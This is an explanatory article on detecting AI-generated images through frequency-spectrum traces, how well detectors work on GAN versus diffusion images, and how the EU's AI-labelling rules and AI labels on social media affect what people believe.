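Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) independently reached the same conclusion in *Watch your Up-Convolution*. They reduced each image's spectrum to a single curve by combining all patterns of the same frequency, whatever their direction, and used it to classify faces with up to 100% accuracy. Either too much or too little energy at high frequencies can reveal a fake. Generators that insert zeros and then apply a learned filter produced too much, while those that use interpolation, such as the nearest-neighbour or bilinear method, produced too little.

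*Watch your Up-Convolution* and the first version of Frank's paper both came out in March 2020. But *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, presents the work of Frank and colleagues as a later use of a similar approach.

The two teams got different results when they tried to remove the traces by changing how GANs are designed and trained. Frank and colleagues tried adding a DCT-based penalty to GAN training, and also a second discriminator that worked on DCT coefficients. Each addition either had no effect or made training collapse. Durall and colleagues succeeded on several GANs by penalising unnatural spectra and adding three layers with larger filters at the end of the generator. The usual 3 × 3 filters were not enough.

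Later experiments support the view that the traces are at least partly avoidable. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) changed only the last enlargement step in several GANs. Every version that inserted zeros had an unnatural spectrum at high frequencies, but 22 of the 24 versions that used interpolation did not. Images from the interpolating versions also evaded a detector that relied on how the spectrum falls off. However, Chandrasegaran and colleagues measured the same kind of direction-averaged curve as Durall, which can look natural even when the full spectrum contains a grid. Frank's classifier recognised images from a StyleGAN generator that already used interpolation.

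Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the generator and the discriminator separately. They first trained a generator, without a discriminator, to reproduce ten given images. When they penalised errors in the spectrum, the generator's learned filters compensated for the traces of zero insertion, so they concluded that upsampling alone cannot explain the unnatural spectra. In another experiment, the discriminator provided a poor training signal at frequencies with little energy, which in photographs are mostly the high ones. A GAN may therefore keep its traces because its training does not penalise them strongly enough. The 2020 paper's description of the traces as a "structural and fundamental problem" was probably too strong, although Schwarz and colleagues also found that none of the remedies available in 2021 fully removed them.

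### Identifying the generator

Frequency traces can identify which generator made an image only if different generators leave different traces. Frank and colleagues tested whether they do, using real photographs and images from ProGAN, SN-DCGAN, CramerGAN and MMDGAN, with 150,000 images from each of the five sources. They ran the experiment once with bedrooms and once with celebrity portraits, and compared several methods on pixels and on DCT coefficients. With five possible sources, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

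| Method | Bedrooms, pixels | Bedrooms, DCT | Portraits, pixels | Portraits, DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up of similar training images | 39.96% | 81.56% | 29.22% | 71.58% |
| Eigenfaces (linear method) | 47.07% | 94.31% | 57.58% | 88.39% |
| Large network (about 9 million parameters) | 98.33% | 99.61% | 99.70% | 99.91% |
| Small network (about 170,000 parameters) | 98.95% | 99.64% | 97.80% | 99.07% |

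The DCT improved every method in the table, and the simplest ones improved most. The large network, which Yu, Davis and Fritz had designed for this task, was already so accurate on pixels that it had little room to improve. On images of bedrooms, the small network using DCT coefficients was more accurate than the large one using pixels, even though it had less than 2% as many parameters. On portraits, the small network was slightly less accurate than the large one.

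Almost all of the small network's parameters, about 164,000, are in its last layer, which assigns separate weights to each region of the spectrum. This suits traces that always occur at the same frequencies. It may also make the network less effective on generators outside its training data, since a generator with a different design could leave traces at other frequencies.

Training on DCT coefficients also required less data. With 20% of the training images, the small network's accuracy on bedroom images fell from 98.95% to 85.82% when it was trained on pixels, but only from 99.64% to 99.14% when it was trained on DCT coefficients. On portraits, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in both cases. Even the reduced training set contained 100,000 images, far more than an investigator is likely to have from an unfamiliar generator.

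### Blurred, cropped, compressed and noisy images

Frank and colleagues altered about half of the bedroom images to imitate what happens to images on social networks, then repeated the source-identification test with the small network. They trained the network either on clean images or on a set altered in the same way as the test images.

| Alteration | Pixels, clean training | DCT, clean training | Pixels, altered training | DCT, altered training |
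|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 60.56% | 61.42% | 88.23% | 93.61% |
| Cropping | 74.49% | 83.52% | 97.82% | 98.83% |
| JPEG compression | 68.66% | 71.86% | 78.67% | 94.83% |
| Noise | 59.51% | 48.99% | 78.18% | 89.56% |
| Combined | 65.98% | 67.76% | 83.54% | 92.17% |

The figures for clean training overstate how well the network handled altered images, because half of the test images were unaltered. If the network still classified 99.64% of those correctly, it identified only about 44% of the compressed images, about 23% of the blurred ones (hardly better than guessing) and almost none of the noisy ones.

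Noise was the only alteration that made classifiers trained on clean images less accurate with the DCT than with pixels. Random noise adds about the same amount of energy at every frequency, so it easily masks weak patterns at high frequencies. Classifiers trained on noisy images were again more accurate with the DCT.

Training on altered images made a much bigger difference than the choice between pixels and DCT. For compression, it raised accuracy on DCT coefficients by 23 points. In this experiment, though, the team knew exactly which alterations to expect, while someone who runs a detector on images from the internet has to guess how earlier software altered them.

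The "combined" test was probably milder than its name implies. When the classifier was trained on unaltered images, the combined results were close to the average of the four separate tests, which suggests that most altered images received only one alteration. A real upload may go through several in a row. The team also acknowledges that an attacker can alter images specifically to evade the classifier.

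### Unfamiliar generators

In every detection experiment of the 2020 paper, the training and test images came from the same trained generators, but Frank and colleagues expected their approach to remain usable because GANs have to enlarge a small set of numbers into an image. This prediction did not cover the spectra of diffusion models.

Zhang and colleagues had found that spectra help a detector to recognise fake pictures of new subjects when they come from a familiar GAN design. They trained classifiers on real horse pictures and on horse pictures from CycleGAN, which turns one kind of picture into another, then tested them on 14 kinds of picture. The classifiers averaged 92.9% accuracy with spectra and 81.2% with pixels.

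Wang and colleagues tested Zhang's CycleGAN classifiers on images from other generators. They measured average precision, a score for how reliably a detector ranks generated images above real ones. The classifier that used spectra scored 51.4% on ProGAN and 52.7% on StyleGAN, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Wang's own detector worked much better on other generators. The team trained a standard convolutional network on the pixels of 720,000 images, half of them ProGAN images of 20 kinds of object, and blurred or compressed many of the images during training. The version that did best on StyleGAN scored 99.6% there and 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after the team first wrote their paper. Scores were lower for less similar generators, such as 84.5% for BigGAN and 70.5% for a program that sharpens low-resolution photographs.

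These results support the idea that GANs share detectable flaws. But the detector that worked on unfamiliar generators was pixel-based and trained on a large, varied dataset, so its success is not evidence that Frank's frequency-based classifiers would also generalise.

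## How far detectors and labels can limit the harm

How generated media reach their victims affects what a detector or an AI label could do about them. The fraudster who imitated a British chief executive's voice did it in a call, so no website could check the audio. The fake surrender video of Zelenskyy was public, as were the Instagram accounts with generated faces that targeted protests over the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, another case that Frank and colleagues cite in the survey paper. A platform could in principle have run a detector on the video and the faces.

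Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) give further examples in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. A generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused the stock market to dip, and around the 2024 US presidential election Donald Trump shared fabricated images that supposedly showed Taylor Swift supporting him. A warning about the Pentagon picture would have helped only if it had reached traders within minutes.

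The problem was the reverse in Gabon, where critics dismissed a video as fake although nobody ever showed that it was. A detector could have calmed the dispute only if people had trusted it not to flag real videos as fake.

### The prediction that frequency detection would last

In the 2020 paper, Frank and colleagues argue that their method "will remain usable in the future" because GANs turn a short list of numbers into a much larger image. That is true only if generators keep enlarging small grids of values and the enlarging leaves a trace in the spectrum. A detector must also be able to recognise that trace in images from new generators, and the trace must survive ordinary processing and deliberate attempts to remove it.

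The team gave two reasons to doubt that designers could stop using upsampling. A generator without upsampling would lose the advantages of starting from a compact list of numbers. It would also have to work at full resolution throughout, which seemed infeasible "for the foreseeable future" because the StyleGAN in their experiments already had 26.2 million parameters.

Frank put the prediction more boldly in *Recognising fake images using frequency analysis*, Ruhr-Universität Bochum's press release about the paper. He called the traces "a structural problem of all deep learning algorithms" and said the team assumed the traces "will always tell us" whether machine learning had created an image. The experiments covered only GANs, so they could not support a claim about all deep learning. The paper is worded more carefully and refers to "today's GANs".

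### The spectra of diffusion images

*Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all of which generated pictures of bedrooms. The team included Asja Fischer and Thorsten Holz, who had also worked on the frequency study. For each generator, the researchers filtered 10,000 images to bring out their fine detail, then averaged their spectra.

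All five GANs had a grid in their average spectrum. Four of the diffusion models had almost none. The exception was LDM, the latent diffusion model on which Stable Diffusion is based. Its grid was fainter than those of the GANs but clearly visible.

An ordinary diffusion model starts from noise with as many values as the finished image, so it lacks the property on which the 2020 prediction rested. It still upsamples, because the network that estimates the noise shrinks the image internally and enlarges it again. Ricker and colleagues therefore thought it reasonable to suspect traces like those of GANs, but they found almost none. Upsampling evidently doesn't have to leave a visible grid, which agrees with what Schwarz and colleagues had concluded about GANs.

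LDM's decoder is trained partly against a discriminator, as a GAN's generator is. Ricker and colleagues suggest that this could explain LDM's grid. Their main comparison included only one latent model, so they could not separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the decoder's design.

Images from the diffusion models instead contained too little energy at the highest frequencies. To find out why, the researchers followed one model, ADM, through its 1,000 denoising steps. The spectrum was closest to that of real photographs about ten steps before the end, when the image still contained visible noise, and the last steps then removed too much high-frequency energy.

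Ricker and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective for these models. It makes the pictures look better, but it gives the last steps, which produce the finest detail, too little weight for an accurate statistical match to real images. Running the model with more steps reduced the shortfall, so a developer who wants better images might weaken this trace without meaning to.

A simple classifier still recognised diffusion images more accurately from their frequencies than from their pixels, but with either input it was much less accurate on them than on GAN images.

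### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

Ricker and colleagues also tested three existing detectors. A detector gives each image a score and triggers a warning if the score passes a threshold that the operator sets. Because a platform that checks every upload can tolerate few false alarms, the team set the threshold so that 1% of real photographs would trigger a warning, then counted how many generated images did.

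One was Wang and colleagues' pixel-based detector, which had worked well on images from GANs it hadn't been trained on. The others came from teams led by Gragnaniello and Mandelli.

| Detector | Training images | GAN images found | Diffusion images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (better of two versions) | ProGAN | 74.3% | 9.0% |
| Gragnaniello | ProGAN | 99.7% | 25.7% |
| Gragnaniello | StyleGAN2 | 98.9% | 25.1% |
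| Mandelli | Several generators | 29.5% | 2.0% |

Gragnaniello's ProGAN version does much better on a more lenient measure, scoring a random diffusion image higher than a random photograph 91.4% of the time. But many photographs also score fairly high, so a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of them misses about three quarters of the diffusion images.

This version detected 42.1% of the LDM images, a higher share than for any other diffusion model in the main comparison, as one might expect from LDM's grid. But it detected only 1.1% to 4.0% of the images from Midjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion, compared with the 1% that flagging images at random would have detected.

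Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is a problem when most images are real. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives a million images a day and that 10,000 of them are generated. A detector with that rate would wrongly flag 9,900 real images. If it found 25.7% of the generated images, it would correctly flag 2,570, so about four out of five warnings would be wrong. Even if it found every generated image, about half of its warnings would be wrong.

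Wang's detector performed much better after retraining. The team trained new versions of it, each on images from one generator, and each version detected that generator's images almost perfectly. The version trained only on ADM also detected more than 90% of each other diffusion model's images. A version trained on all five diffusion models detected 94.26% of the GAN images, but one trained on all five GANs detected only 26.34% of the diffusion images.

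Ricker and colleagues' explanation is that GAN images have conspicuous traces, and a detector that learns to rely on them misses weaker flaws. Diffusion images lack these traces, so a detector trained on them has to learn flaws that both families share. All these training and test images showed bedrooms, so detectors may transfer less well between the two families in practice.

The 2020 prediction therefore holds in a limited sense. Researchers can still train a program to recognise images from a known generator, but a detector trained on GAN images does not keep working when the technology changes. Nobody had solved this problem by 2026. Liu and colleagues found that existing detectors often did badly on unfamiliar generators, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues called the problem "an ongoing challenge". They also found no clear evidence that social media platforms use such detectors.

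### Altered images and deliberate evasion

Ricker and colleagues found that compression and blurring, which had already caused difficulties in the 2020 experiments, reduced the detectability of diffusion images more than that of GAN images.

Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent because an attacker can alter an image to fool a particular detector. The 2020 paper reports that Carlini and Farid had defeated its classifier with specially calculated alterations, so the prediction never applied to skilled attackers. A detector may still catch people who post generated images without trying to evade detection, and it can help investigators decide which suspicious images to examine first.

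### More detection research, or learning to live with generated media

The survey paper makes two recommendations that seem to conflict. In the results, Frank and colleagues call for more research on automatic detection because people are mostly guessing. In the conclusion, they write that "perfect technical detection seems unattainable" and that research should therefore focus on how to live with generative AI instead of how to avoid it.

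The two views are compatible if detection can be useful without being perfect. But the survey tested people, so its data don't show how good detection programs can become. Ricker's results, from a team with some of the same members, are better evidence for the pessimistic view.

The team describes living with generated media as largely a matter of finding out what people accept. People might not mind a generated summary of product reviews but object to a generated news article or a therapy chatbot. They may judge the same item differently in an advertisement and in a news report. The team wants lawmakers to regulate early, based on scientific evidence, and to limit the harm without losing the benefits.

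### The EU's labelling duty

The European Union uses labels as one of its main tools. Article 50 of its AI Act imposes two duties, according to guidance from FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. Generated text, images, video and audio must carry a machine-readable mark so that software can recognise them. Deepfakes and AI-generated texts published on matters of public interest must also carry a clear label for the public.

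The duty to label content visibly took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). An amending law moved the date for machine-readable marks for some systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

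According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), providers had to mark the output of generators put on the market on or after 2 August from that day, and had until 2 December 2026 to comply for older systems. That grace period ended too recently for anyone to know how well companies are complying. It was short compared with the 16-month delay the same law granted for some high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*).

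The EU's amendment goes further than labels by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban starts in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A label would do little for the victims, who suffer even when every viewer knows the images are fake.

Criminals can ignore the law, and marks can disappear by accident. Several platforms read C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes this metadata, as does sharing the file through a service that doesn't support the standard. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn also require users to disclose realistic synthetic content, but this depends on users being honest.

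### How labels affect what people believe

An AI label shows that an image is AI-generated, but people may take it as a judgment on whether the accompanying story is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied whether people do this. Jonas Ricker, Lea Schönherr, Asja Fischer and Thorsten Holz, all co-authors of the three-country survey, worked on the study, but Eisenhofer did not.

The researchers first held five online focus groups with 18 people, most of whom liked the idea of labels. They then ran a preregistered survey with 1,354 participants, about half from the USA and half from the EU. Each participant saw posts that looked like news on social media and judged whether the claims were true. True and false claims each appeared with both photographs and generated images. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw a correct label on every generated image, and a third saw some generated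 images without labels and some photographs wrongly labelled.

Labels helped with the posts they were meant for, which were false claims shown with a generated image. On these posts, 84.9% of answers were correct in the two groups with labels, compared with 82.1% in the control group. The 84.9% includes the group with faulty labels, which did worse on these posts than the correctly labelled group, so accurate labels alone helped somewhat more.

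The labels also made participants less willing to believe true claims illustrated with generated images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with photographs. Their judgements of true claims with photographs did not change significantly.

The benefit and the harm of labels roughly cancelled out for false claims, as participants with and without labels believed 28% of them overall. But those with labels believed 41% of the true claims, compared with 43% in the control group. Their *d′*, a measure of how well people told true claims from false ones, was 0.41, compared with 0.47 in the control group. This difference is very small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse judges overall. The evidence that labels change belief in particular kinds of post is much stronger.

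In daily life the balance would depend on which kinds of post people see. The experiment used equal numbers of all four kinds, but most news agencies don't yet illustrate articles with realistic generated images, so distrust of true stories with such images may currently do little damage. Misleading use of real photographs is a larger concern, because people still spread many false stories with pictures that are cropped or taken out of context.

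Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Participants may have assumed that a platform labels every false post, which would make an unlabelled one seem trustworthy. Labels may also have drawn their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. The reluctance to believe true stories with generated images may come from a general dislike of AI content. If so, it could fade as such images become more common. In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), Höltervennhoff says people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate in their judgments."

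### Missing and wrong labels

When people rely on labels, a generated image without one can be more convincing, so an attacker who avoids the label could benefit from the labelling system. Participants in the group with faulty labels were less likely to reject false claims with generated images than those who saw every such image labelled. Wrong labels on photographs had no significant effect, although the researchers note that they may have had too few such trials to detect one.

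People are also poor at telling whether labels are correct. In the group where every label was right, 67.3% of participants said they had seen unlabelled generated images, and 48.9% thought some photographs had been labelled by mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may have suggested these answers. But if people recognise generated media as poorly as they did in the three-country survey, they cannot reliably check a label by eye.

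Most participants expected users to lose trust in labels after even occasional errors. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. A platform that used a detector to assign labels would risk many more such complaints.

Three quarters of the participants who had seen labels nevertheless wanted them on real platforms. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend keeping labels as one measure among several, explaining to users that a label doesn't show whether a post is true, and continuing to remove harmful posts. They also suggest certifying authentic material. YouTube, for example, displays "Captured with a camera" when a video's metadata confirms its origin. Such a notice might help in a case like Gabon's. But many genuine recordings will lack this metadata, and viewers could mistake the missing notice for a sign of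 forgery.
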